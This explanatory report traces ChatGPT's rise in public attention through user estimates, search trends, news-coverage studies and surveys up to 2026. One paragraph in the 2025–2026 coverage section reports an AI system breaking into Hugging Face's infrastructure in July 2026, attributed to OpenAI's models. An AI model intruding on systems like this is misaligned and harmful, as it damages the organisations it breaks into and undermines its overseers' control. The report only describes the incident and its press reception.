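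On 28 November, two days before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI gave developers a new instruction-following model from the same family, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. The two models were similar, so much of the difference in attention probably came from ChatGPT's format and intended audience. BlenderBot 3 was also a free chat page, but its answers were much weaker and it made little lasting impression. These cases suggest that ChatGPT needed both a good model and a simple way to talk to it. However, they are only two cases, and they also differ from ChatGPT in their publicity and their makers' reputations.

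Screenshots are the best documented of the five differences, and the hardest to interpret. Schulman recalled that they filled his Twitter feed in the days after the launch. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* found screenshots automatically by looking for the background colours of ChatGPT's interface, then used software to read their text. This yielded 93,623 prompts in under four months. The largest topic was COVID-19 vaccination, with 650 prompts, followed by rap lyrics (637), translation (583) and role-playing games (547). The ten largest topics made up only about 5% of the prompts, so the prompts people shared covered a wide range of subjects.

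The count shows that people shared ChatGPT's answers on a large scale, but not whether sharing brought in new users or simply grew along with them. Sharing may explain why OpenAI's testers were indifferent. They didn't know what to ask and had no stream of other people's examples to copy, whereas someone who joined in December had probably just seen a poem ChatGPT had written for a friend or code it had corrected for a colleague. This explanation is conjecture and would be hard to test now.

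ChatGPT stayed online, whereas Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day and Meta withdrew Galactica after three. ChatGPT also made things up, and users found ways around its restrictions, but it refused many offensive requests. Agarwal said the model had learned to refuse from the preferences of the people who rated its answers. OpenAI had called it a research preview, which perhaps made reporters more forgiving of its mistakes than of those made by Galactica, which Meta had presented as an aid to science.

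### The estimate of 100 million users

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated from web traffic that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. OpenAI did not publish the figure. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported the estimate at the start of February, along with its main input, the analytics company Similarweb's count of about 13 million different visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. UBS's figure for January was actually 123 million, up 116% on December, according to Wodecki (2023) in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*. That implies about 57 million in December.

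Most people used it lightly, judging by the daily and monthly figures. If 13 million people visited on an average day in January and 123 million visited at least once that month, the average visitor came on about three days (13 million × 31 ÷ 123 million ≈ 3.3). Some must have come only once, out of curiosity.

The total is uncertain for several reasons. Similarweb counts devices, as DataReportal's *Digital 2026* explains, so someone who used ChatGPT on a laptop and a phone could count twice. Visitors also include people who gave up at the login page or found the servers full. Both problems would make the estimate too high. It could also be too low, since several people can share one computer, and by 2025 OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT were higher than Similarweb's. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* (2023) describes the UBS estimate as based only "in part" on Similarweb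 data, so UBS must have added its own assumptions.

A Forbes story published the same month put the number of ChatGPT users at more than 5 million. That is a twentieth of the UBS figure of 100 million and is very hard to reconcile with 13 million visitors a day, so it was probably out of date by the time it appeared. A Pew survey is a better check. In March 2023, 14% of American adults, or roughly 36 million people, said they had tried ChatGPT. A worldwide total of around 100 million a few weeks earlier is therefore plausible, though anything from about 60 million upwards would fit the survey reasonably well. It is safe to say that ChatGPT had tens of millions of users, and 100 million is a fair round estimate that could easily be wrong by a third.

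The earlier milestone, a million users in five days, has a different weakness. It rests on tweets by OpenAI's executives, who had an obvious interest in announcing it. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, saw no strong reason to doubt the claim but called it imprecise. The figure seems believable, since ChatGPT's servers were failing under the load.

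AI Impacts also collected growth figures for other popular apps and found that ChatGPT had not set a record, because the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown substantially faster in 2016. The UBS analysts had written only that they could not recall a faster rise for a consumer internet app, but news reports called it a record. Pokémon GO had months of advance publicity and a famous brand, while AI Impacts found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before it launched, which makes ChatGPT's growth more surprising than its ranking suggests. In July 2023, Meta's social network Threads reached 100 million sign-ups in five days, helped greatly by Instagram.

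### Search interest from 2004 to 2026

Several partial, overlapping series show the general trend in searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" clearly, but no single published series covers both terms on one scale from before the pandemic to 2026.

Before ChatGPT, AI was a minor search topic. Domo, a software company, charted searches for "AI" over the twenty years from January 2004 and found very few until a spike between October 2011 and January 2012. Domo guessed that Apple's launch of Siri caused the spike, but a Brazilian pop song, "Ai Se Eu Te Pego", is at least as likely a cause. The song was a hit across Latin America and Europe that winter, and anyone who typed its title into Google was also searching for "ai".

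In February 2021 AI scored 61 on a worldwide Google Trends chart, behind cybersecurity at 73, according to *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence*. Both scores are that high only because the chart ends before the later peak.

Google searches for both the term "AI" and the topic of artificial intelligence rose steeply from the end of November 2022. News coverage rose at the same time, and Ryazanov and colleagues found that it followed the same pattern as searches. The timing makes ChatGPT the obvious trigger, since nothing else that week could plausibly have prompted the searches.

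Ahrefs' *ChatGPT Gets Googled More Than YouTube, Instagram, Facebook, and TikTok* estimates that searches for "ChatGPT" grew from nothing to about 460 million a month by August 2025. Between early 2022 and August 2025, searches for Google's own name and products fell from about 1.1 billion to 713 million. By July 2026, "chatgpt" was the most common search in the world, with 842 million that month, ahead of "whatsapp web" at 498 million, according to SEO-Day's *Top Google searches July 2026*. In the United States it had 95 million, ahead of "youtube" at 86 million.

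Those two ChatGPT figures are not reliable evidence of 83% growth in a year, because the companies that sell this data estimate it differently. Most of these searches probably now come from habit rather than curiosity.

Search interest in "AI" also seems to have stayed high. In *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States*, Canback (2026) compared it with other popular American searches in March 2026, including Donald Trump, Taylor Swift and the iPhone, and concluded that AI had captured the country's attention. That doesn't look like the loss of interest described in Downs's issue-attention cycle, though a comparison between subjects can't show whether searches for AI had fallen from an earlier peak.

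The recent rise in Google Trends figures may include searches that no person made, because chatbots often search the web to answer a question and may split one question into several searches. Assertive Media, a marketing agency, notes in *Could query fan outs impact Google Trends demand data* that worldwide interest in "seo" (search engine optimisation) changed little for twenty years, then rose sharply between 2025 and 2026. Google says it filters out automated traffic, and the agency offers no proof that the filter fails, but such a sudden increase in people's interest in the subject seems unlikely.

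Search interest may also be a poor stand-in for public awareness. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combined American searches for 20 AI-related terms into a single index and compared it with the share of people who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but the comparison covered only three survey dates. With so few points, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong more than half the time, so this check can't confirm that the index tracks awareness, though it may well do so.

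### Later launches

Microsoft and Google rushed to respond to ChatGPT. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and the next day Microsoft showed a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. Both got plenty of press, partly for their mistakes. A Google advertisement showed Bard getting a fact about a space telescope wrong, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. A week later a *New York Times* columnist published a long conversation in which Bing's chatbot told him it loved him.

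Bing Chat drew about 370 English tweets a day, against nearly 15,000 for ChatGPT. The Bing Chat count is certainly too low. It left out tweets that said only "Bing" or "the new Bing". The researchers also took 22 February as the release date and discarded earlier tweets, which excluded reactions to both the announcement and the columnist's conversation. Even ten times as many tweets would leave Bing Chat far behind. Microsoft let people in through a waiting list at first, and Google did not open Bard, to a limited public, until 21 March, so for weeks people could read about both chatbots but try only ChatGPT.

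*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted headlines about ChatGPT and AI by month, found a sharp rise from December 2022 to March 2023, and credited part of it to Bing, Bard and GPT-4. That explanation is reasonable, but all three came out within about six weeks, and monthly totals can't separate their effects from each other or from growing interest in ChatGPT.

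GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, had the strongest measured effect of the three. People posted 245,174 English tweets about it in 13 days, a faster rate than ChatGPT's average since its launch. The comparison favors GPT-4 because it covers that model's first 13 days but ChatGPT's first four months. Still, GPT-4 was initially available mainly to people who paid for ChatGPT, so a launch no longer needed to be free to get attention once chatbots had an audience.

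News about AI companies also drew public interest. Statista's *Interest in OpenAI on Google searches from September 2022 to June 2024* shows that worldwide searches for "OpenAI" in that period peaked in the week ending 19 November 2023, when the company's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Most people who wanted the chatbot would have searched for "ChatGPT", so searches for "OpenAI" are probably a better gauge of interest in news about the company than of interest in using its products.

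The next surge of public attention came when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model worked through problems step by step and rivalled OpenAI's best public models at a far lower price. A week later, DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's US download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day because investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

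DeepSeek finished seventh on Google's worldwide list of trending searches for 2025, and Google's own chatbot Gemini, the successor to Bard, finished first, according to Çelebi (2025), in *Google's top search of 2025 was "Gemini"*. The list ranks searches by growth over the previous year, not by volume, as Search Engine Journal explains. This method favors newcomers like DeepSeek, which few people had heard of in 2024, over ChatGPT, which had far more searches than either chatbot but less room to grow. Gemini's first place is more impressive because it was already well known. Google doesn't give the search volumes behind the ranking, so the list can't be used to compare searches for DeepSeek in January 2025 with searches for ChatGPT in its first weeks.

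## How news coverage changed after ChatGPT

Most news organisations gave ChatGPT little attention for about two months. The Tow Center's counts from Media Cloud, published in Columbia Journalism Review, show that online news sites noticed the launch but increased their coverage sharply only in January and February 2023. Around that time, BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to make content, and Microsoft and Google announced Bing Chat and Bard.

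The Decoder's *ChatGPT sparks media frenzy similar to Bitcoin in 2021* dates the peak in coverage to 7 and 8 February, around the time of Microsoft's Bing announcement. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI had already increased coverage in late January. Coverage then stayed at more than twice its late-January level for months, and a US congressional hearing set off another spike in May.

UBS estimated that ChatGPT already had about 57 million users in December 2022, when the press was still paying it little attention, so news coverage can't explain much of its early growth. Agenda-setting theory holds that the news directs the public's attention, but in this case the public's attention came first. This sequence doesn't show whether later coverage changed what people knew or thought about AI.

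Journalists mostly followed the AI companies' lead. On television, business channels covered chatbots more than general cable news channels did, and CNBC covered them most. Among the general channels, CNN and Fox News gave ChatGPT more time than MSNBC did. CNN and Fox both discussed its effects on schools and jobs, and Fox also accused ChatGPT of political bias, with one host calling it a "woke superweapon". Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained that coverage tends to start from what companies say their technology will do.

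By May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots were getting about as much online coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked. Bitcoin had taken more than a decade to get that much coverage. Chatbots were also getting much more coverage than virtual reality and deepfakes. But coverage of cryptocurrency had climbed much higher since 2021, after the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was arrested in December, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. That was a bigger story for business and technology reporters that month, which may partly explain why they were slow to take up ChatGPT.

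### How much coverage grew

Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after it. Their final set contained 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from 18 free news sites. The monthly average rose 6.4-fold, from 132 articles to 842.

In their abstract, they wrote that media attention "rose tenfold", but none of their figures for the whole sample supports that. The number of sentences about AI rose a little over sevenfold. The average article mentioned AI 11.8 times, up from 8.8, but even total mentions rose only about 8.5-fold. Coverage did grow roughly tenfold on the five Indian sites, which may be where the abstract's figure comes from.

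The way the researchers collected articles may have overstated or understated the increase. In mid-2023 they ran 54 Google searches, one for each of three keywords on each of 18 sites. They noted signs that Google favours recent pages, which would leave out older articles and exaggerate the rise. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles and 3.5% of the MSN articles came from before ChatGPT's launch. For Fox News, that implies about a hundredfold increase, which is hard to believe because AI picture generators and Google's supposedly sentient chatbot were already in the news in the summer of 2022.

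Google's limit on search results could instead have made the rise look too small. Google usually shows only a few hundred results, however many pages match, and the searches returned 15,539 articles, an average of about 288 per search. If the busiest sites reached that limit, some of their articles from 2023 are missing. Ryazanov and colleagues judged that the possible biases did not seriously compromise the data.

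*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) found a similar increase using different outlets and a different method. It used the Muck Rack media database to count headlines about AI in ten newspapers from five countries over almost exactly the same twelve months. There were 273 headlines before the launch and 1,409 after it, a 5.2-fold increase. A five- to sixfold rise in the first six months therefore looks fairly secure.

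Their count of headlines rose every month, from 44 in November to 446 in May. The rise therefore began with the launch and continued, which fits both the early increase that Ryazanov and colleagues found and the later surge in the Tow Center's data.

Growth varied widely between outlets, some of which had covered AI for years while others took it up in a few weeks. Coverage tripled on BuzzFeed and grew more than sixfold on Forbes, which had published the most about AI before the launch. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a German national daily, published 2.3 times as many AI headlines, and the Münchner Merkur, a regional newspaper in Bavaria, published 38 times as many.

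In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles that the ProQuest database lists as mainly about AI in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015. Coverage then rose to a peak in 2019, fell with some fluctuations, and surged in 2023. Nguyen and Hekman, whose four outlets also included the *New York Times*, had found a similar decline before ChatGPT, but with a peak in 2018. The surge after the launch therefore started from a low point, at least in these newspapers.

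### Danger in the coverage

Ryazanov and colleagues also studied how journalists wrote about AI. They used software to label every sentence that mentioned AI with *semantic frames*, which are standard types of situation, each with set roles. "Artists warn against AI images", for example, fits the frame for a warning, with the artists as speaker and the images as topic. The researchers picked out 19 common frames connected with danger, including risk, theft, weapons and deception.

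Two annotators then read 400 randomly chosen sentences that contained at least one of these frames, half from before the launch and half from after it. They recorded whether AI was the source of the danger, a defence against it, or neither. The table shows the main results.

| Measure | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related frames, as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
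| Danger sentences where AI is the source, first annotator | 35% | 64% |
| Danger sentences where AI is the source, second annotator | 31% | 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a vague threat from AI, first annotator | 13% | 28% |
| Danger sentences with a vague threat from AI, second annotator | 16% | 30.5% |

The first row probably overstates the change. After the launch, the average article mentioned AI about a third more often, so it had more sentences in which a danger-related word could turn up. The second row doesn't have this problem, and it shows a rise of about a quarter.

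AI's role in the danger sentences changed much more. Before the launch, about a third presented AI as the threat, and the rest were neutral or presented AI as helping against another danger. Afterwards, about two-thirds presented AI as the threat. With 200 sentences in each half, a shift of 30 points is too large to plausibly be chance, and the two annotators agreed on more than three-quarters of the sentences. These percentages cover only sentences with danger-related language, so they don't mean that two-thirds of AI coverage was about danger.

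Much of the increase came from sentences about specific misuses of AI, such as fraud and cheating at school. Much of the rest came from sentences that mentioned the "risks" or "dangers" of AI without saying what they were. The share of frames about warnings tripled. The frame for "problems" in general fell by almost 40%, and Ryazanov and colleagues couldn't explain why.

Vicsek and colleagues' work suggests one possible reason. They also analysed 208 articles in detail, all from July 2021 to June 2022, a period that overlaps with Ryazanov and colleagues' sample by only a month. The most common criticism of AI in these articles was that it did not work very well, and 53% of them mentioned its shortcomings. Only five mentioned fears of massive job losses. After ChatGPT, journalists may have written less about what AI couldn't do and more about what people might do with it, but this is a guess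 because the two studies used different outlets and methods.

Both before and after ChatGPT's launch, about 1.9% of articles about AI mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people. But AI coverage grew, so the number of these articles rose from 15 in the six months before the launch to 100 in the six months after. An ordinary newspaper reader was therefore far more likely to come across the idea.

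After ChatGPT's launch, language that treats AI as a person, such as "AI thinks" or "the chatbot said", fell from 3.2% to 2.3% of sentences about AI, but the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011. The share was high before the launch partly because more than a fifth of the earlier examples were about what AI "thinks" a celebrity would look like at a different age. The annotators often disagreed about this kind of language, because the one trained in computer science tended to see ordinary technical terms where the social scientist saw a machine described as human.

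Journalists also quoted people more. Frames for statements became about 40% more common relative to other frames, and frames for leaders, such as chief executives and politicians, became about 70% more common. Ryazanov and colleagues worried that this worsened an older problem, companies' dominance of the debate about AI.

### Why other studies found a milder tone

In *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, Xian, Li and colleagues analyzed 24,827 English-language articles about large language models, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. Software rated 66% of the articles as neutral and 28% as positive, which leaves about 6% negative.

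Part of the gap comes from what they counted as news. Their set includes 3,076 items, an eighth of the total, from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' own announcements. Such announcements are seldom negative about the companies' products. These services fall in the category of local and specialised American outlets, which was the most positive. International outlets came next, and American national newspapers were the least positive.

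Press releases and republished stories can greatly affect studies of AI news coverage. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used GDELT to find 921,057 links to articles about AI from outlets in six countries. To remove press releases and aggregators, they kept only sites on a Media Cloud list of news sources, which left 178,172 links, fewer than one in five. Some of the discarded sites may have been real newspapers missing from the list, but a researcher who skipped this step would be studying a very different set of texts.

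Software that rates tone also measures something different from software that looks for danger-related language. An article calmly explaining that criminals use chatbots to write convincing emails would be neutral in tone but still count as containing danger-related language. Xian and colleagues gave each article a single rating, so a frightening paragraph in a long report could have little effect on the result. They also used a model trained on tweets, which tend to be more openly emotional than news reports. The model rated about 74% of a test set of tweets correctly, and they acknowledged that it might do worse on news.

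Xian and colleagues found that articles about business and new products were generally positive, and those about regulation and security were neutral to negative. Regulation and security made up 35% of Canadian articles and 31% of British ones, while 38% of Indian articles were about companies developing the technology.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) applied a closely related model to 22,230 articles from ten technology sites, including *Wired* and *The Verge*. It found that coverage was mostly positive up to July 2024, but positive and negative content had both increased since 2022, so neutral text had become less common. Looking at only one of these increases would suggest either a turn against AI or hype.

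Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI between January 2022 and September 2024 were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But North American coverage of AI was less negative than coverage of other subjects in the same newspapers. In a comparison group of articles that were not mainly about AI, 41% were negative.

That comparison is limited because Piper and Pearman drew the other articles from their own search results, so most of them mentioned AI in passing and may not represent the news in general. They also found that cautionary messages were 15 percentage points more common in North American articles, but the gap shrank to 5 points once they accounted for the articles' overall tone. Much of the caution therefore reflects how North American journalists write about most things.

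Some of the apparent disagreement is about hype rather than danger. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics of the press had claimed. Journalists more often presented AI as certain to change society in unpredictable ways, and in all three newspapers they compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. These findings are compatible with a rise in warnings. Magalhães thought that treating AI as inevitable still served big technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to resist AI.

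Vicsek and colleagues' findings on tone are also consistent with a later turn towards danger, because all 208 articles they studied came out before ChatGPT. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The difference between newspapers was larger than that gap. In the *Wall Street Journal*, 58% of articles mainly described benefits, while half of those in the *Washington Post* mainly described costs. A study of only one of these newspapers could therefore have found that coverage leaned towards benefits or towards costs, depending on which newspaper it used.

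Tone varied even more with whom journalists quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. University researchers who were building a system were about as keen on it as company staff, so the important distinction was whether the people quoted had made the system. This does not show that the sources caused the tone, since a journalist writing a critical piece may look for critics.

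Allaham and colleagues found that, among the American outlets in their sample, right-leaning ones writing about the dangers of AI most often covered misuse by malicious people, while left-leaning ones concentrated on social, economic and environmental harm. The sample consists of the 31,252 articles they could download without meeting a paywall or a missing page, so it represents free news better than it does the subscription newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied.

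### Anxious headlines

Sanguinetti and Palomo doubted that sorting articles into positive and negative was useful. Instead, they built an index of "AI anxiety" for headlines, based on the idea that journalists make readers uneasy when they present AI as an independent, mysterious force. The index combines nine features. A headline scores higher if it presents AI as acting, uses a verb that normally describes people, suggests an uncertain future, or mentions a threat such as machines replacing humans. It scores lower if it names real people, places or organisations.

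After ChatGPT's launch, the index rose 10.6% overall. It fell 6.8% in the five national newspapers and rose 61.4% in the five regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggested that regional newsrooms that suddenly had to cover AI lacked the expertise to do it calmly.

The overall regional increase is larger than the increase at any of the four regional newspapers the paper discusses individually, which ranged from 16% at the *Manchester Evening News* to 59% at *La Voz de Galicia* in Spain. A change in the mix of newspapers probably explains this. *La Voz* had the lowest anxiety score of all ten newspapers, and the paper's figures imply that it supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before the launch but only about a third afterwards. The *Manchester Evening News*, which had the highest score, published 27 times as many headlines after the launch as before. This shift would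 have raised the regional average even if neither newspaper had changed its style.

The index also mixes anxiety with ordinary techniques for attracting clicks, since question marks, pronouns and easy words all raise a headline's score. Its nine features don't fit together especially well statistically, but it is still useful for showing that newspapers with long experience of AI, such as *La Voz*, tended to write about it in more concrete terms. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after the launch, though the positive share fell by about a quarter and the negative share rose by more than half.

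### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Most of the academic studies stop in 2023 or 2024. The most complete figures since then come from CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for companies. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 countries and other markets. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) covers January to June 2026, and Doglu's *AI Reputation in Media* (2026) reports the results for July to September.

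| Measure | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles analysed | 12,000 | 6,006 | 3,481 |
| Positive | 57% | 47% | 32% |
| Balanced | not given | 12% | 32% |
| AI mainly as an opportunity | 72% | not given | 59% |
| AI mainly as a risk or harm | 28% | not given | 41% |

CARMA's article counts can't show whether journalists wrote more about AI, because the firm analysed between 1,000 and 1,200 articles a month in every period, which looks like a fixed sample size. The percentages are more informative if the firm sorted the articles the same way each time.

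Positive coverage fell a lot in 2026, but most of it seems to have become balanced rather than negative. The share of articles that were neither positive nor balanced fell from 41% in the first half of the year to 36% in the third quarter. Doglu cautions against concluding that the press had turned against AI, because stories now tended to include both enthusiasm and criticism.

In 2025 a few companies and their leaders dominated AI news. ChatGPT appeared in 36% of the articles, DeepSeek in 19% and Anthropic's chatbot Claude in 4%. Among the leaders of AI companies, Sam Altman got a third of the attention. Chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators, and CARMA's *Why your AI Messaging is losing its Audience* found that they generated the most positive coverage. This fits Vicsek and colleagues' sample, where people with a stake in a product brought a favourable tone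 to the coverage. Optimism in 2025 tended to jump around product launches, conferences and large investments and then fade.

According to Communicate Online's *AI is no longer just a tool*, news coverage of AI had concentrated on productivity and economic opportunity, but in the first half of 2026 journalists increasingly wrote about national security, export controls and countries' dependence on foreign technology. Signs of trust in AI in news coverage fell from 35% to 26%, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds*.

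News coverage changed most sharply after an incident in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Journalists first covered this as a cybersecurity story, then as evidence that people could lose control of AI systems. In September, fear and concern made up 38% of the emotions CARMA identified in coverage, exceeding excitement, at 32%, for the first time in its series.

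## How people came to know and use chatbots

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested whether people in the Netherlands learned about ChatGPT from the news, which counts of articles alone can't show. They surveyed the same adults several times in 2023 and collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that 17 outlets published between January and October (a newspaper and its website counted separately). This let them see who had first heard of ChatGPT after the previous survey round, and how much those people's usual news sources had written about it.

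### What Dutch readers learned from the news

Respondents said on how many days in a typical week they used each outlet. For each round of the survey, Dubèl and colleagues multiplied those days by the number of ChatGPT articles the outlet had published in the previous four weeks. They added up the results for all the outlets and took the natural logarithm, because a few people had very high totals:

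exposure = ln (sum over outlets of days of use × number of ChatGPT articles)

Suppose someone reads a newspaper six days a week and checks a news site every day, and in four weeks the newspaper ran 15 articles about ChatGPT and the site ran 10. Their sum is 6 × 15 + 7 × 10 = 160, which gives a score of about 5.1. Someone who checks only the site has a sum of 70 and a score of about 4.2. The score measures how much ChatGPT coverage a person could have seen, not how much they read, so someone who buys the newspaper for the football gets the same score as someone who reads every page.

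At each round, the researchers looked only at people who had not heard of ChatGPT by the previous round. The table shows the share of this group who had since heard of it, and the last column combines these shares cumulatively across rounds.

| Survey round | People not yet aware before it | Share of them who had now heard of ChatGPT | Total aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2023 | 1,212 (everyone) | 56% | 56% |
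| March–April 2023 | 466 | 38% | 73% |
| July–August 2023 | 234 | 39% | 83% |
| September–October 2023 | 127 | 28% | 88% |

Roughly 88% of people had heard of ChatGPT by the autumn. After the first round, 44% had not. Of those, 62% were still unaware in the next round, then 61% of the remainder, then 72%, which leaves about 12% (0.44 × 0.62 × 0.61 × 0.72). This calculation ignores people who dropped out, and the sample shrank from 1,212 to 750. But the counts imply that people who had not heard of ChatGPT left at about the same rate as everyone else, so dropouts probably didn't distort the total much.

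Other features of the survey probably make 88% too high for the Dutch population. Members of an online panel may be more open to technology than most people. Some may have known about ChatGPT in April because the survey had asked them about it in January. Dubèl and colleagues also removed anyone who said they had heard of ChatGPT and later said they hadn't, since such people may have been trying to skip the follow-up questions. This was sensible, but it means that awareness in the data can only rise.

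People with more exposure to news about ChatGPT were more likely to learn of it. Dubèl and colleagues estimated that someone with average exposure had a 49% chance of having learned about ChatGPT, compared with 54% for someone one standard deviation above the average and 45% for someone one standard deviation below. Their model held age, gender, education, television news, social media use, optimism about technology and online skills constant.

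News exposure had a modest effect, and adding it to the model raised a standard measure of fit only from 0.20 to 0.21. Education mattered much more. The odds of learning about ChatGPT were about 2.5 times as high for people with higher education as for those with a middling education, but only about 1.4 times as high for people with high news exposure as for those with low exposure. The exposure score is crude, so it may understate the effect of news. The effect could also be smaller, because people who follow the news closely may talk more with others who do, and may have heard about ChatGPT from them. The researchers counted articles from before each round, so the news at least came first.

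Dubèl and colleagues found that news exposure did not change what people thought of ChatGPT. They asked people whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse, and how large its effect on society would be. They then recalculated the exposure score to account for how positive or negative each outlet's sentences about ChatGPT were. Neither positive nor negative coverage made a detectable difference to people's later answers once the model accounted for their earlier ones. The researchers had expected the early stages of a moral panic, a burst of intense and mostly negative public concern, but found no sign of one.

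Finding an effect on awareness but not on opinion looks like Cohen's observation that the press influences which subjects people think about more than their opinions. It isn't quite a test of agenda-setting, because people can easily have heard of something without thinking it important. The lack of an effect on opinion is also weaker evidence than the effect on awareness. The tone of the Dutch coverage was fairly stable through 2023, so readers may not have seen different enough coverage for a difference in opinion to appear.

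### Hearing about AI in the United States

No comparable American study followed the same people over time, but since the end of 2022 Pew has asked new samples how much they have heard or read about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the February 2026 survey, gives the results from every round.

| Survey dates | A lot | A little | Nothing at all |
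|---|---|---|---|
| 12–18 December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| 17–23 February 2026 | 48% | 48% | 3% |

The first survey took place two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. If the launch had already caught some people's attention, the figure before it was lower than 26%.

The share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points between each of the first four Pew surveys. Searches and news articles jumped in early 2023, but awareness rose steadily, perhaps because people judge how much they have heard by what has accumulated over months or years. The rise seems to stop in 2026, but Pew dropped its introductory description of AI that year, so it is impossible to tell whether awareness levelled off.

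Awareness of chatbots grew faster than awareness of AI in general. In August 2024, 28% of Americans had heard a lot about chatbots and 44% had heard a little. Gottfried and colleagues report that by February 2026, 44% had heard a lot and 43% a little. Over the same period, the share who had heard a lot about AI in general rose by eight points, half as much. By 2026, nearly as many people had heard a lot about chatbots as about AI.

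For a good number of people, AI and chatbots had become almost the same subject. When asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% of Americans named chatbots, 2% named virtual assistants, and fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars. In 2018, majorities had picked virtual assistants and driverless cars from a list as technologies that use AI. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because choosing from a list is much easier than coming up with an answer, but driverless cars are clearly no longer a prominent part of how the public pictures AI.

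In August 2024, 72% of Americans had heard of AI chatbots, almost a year after 88% of the Dutch sample had heard of ChatGPT. Some of that gap could be a real difference between the countries, but some may come from differences between the surveys. Pew recruits its respondents by post and includes people who don't go online. It also asked about "AI chatbots", with ChatGPT as an example, and some people may know the brand without knowing the category.

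### From hearing to using

In 2024, 33% of American adults had used a chatbot, and in 2026, 49% used one, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). News reports tended to treat these figures as answers to the same question. For example, Guskin and Schreier wrote for ABC News in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) that 49% had used chatbots before. But the 2024 question asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which also counted those who had tried one and stopped, so the 16-point rise is more likely too small than too large.

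Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who had heard of chatbots rose from 72% to 87%, and the share who used them rose from 33% to 49%. Use among those who had heard of them therefore rose from 46% to 56%. If that rate had stayed at 46%, wider awareness alone would have raised overall use to about 40%. So roughly seven points of the 16-point rise in use came from wider awareness and nine from greater take-up among people who knew about chatbots, though this split is approximate because the wording changed.

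At least 38% of American adults have heard of chatbots but don't use them. When Pew asked all non-users about possible reasons, six in ten called lack of interest a major one. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next, and fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason. Only 5% thought it highly likely that they would use a chatbot in the next year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. These answers suggest that growth in the United States will slow, though people often predict their own behaviour poorly.

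About a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day, including 4% who say they do so almost constantly, and another quarter use one several times a week or less. The most common purpose is looking up information, which about four in ten adults use chatbots for. Among people with jobs, 38% use them for work. Only 13% of adults get news from them, and one in ten uses them for emotional support.

Most chatbot users still use ChatGPT. In 2026, 44% of adults used it, or about nine in ten chatbot users, up from 34% of adults a year earlier. About a quarter of adults used Google's Gemini and one in ten or fewer used Claude, so many people evidently used more than one chatbot.

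### Age, income and sex

Age makes the largest difference to chatbot use in the United States, as the figures for February 2026 show.

| Group | Heard a lot about chatbots | Heard nothing about chatbots | Use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 5% | 66% |
| Ages 30–49 | 52% | 7% | 61% |
| Ages 50–64 | 35% | 11% | 42% |
| Ages 65 and over | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| Lower income | 36% | 20% | 41% |
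| Middle income | 44% | 10% | 49% |
| Upper income | 59% | 4% | 66% |

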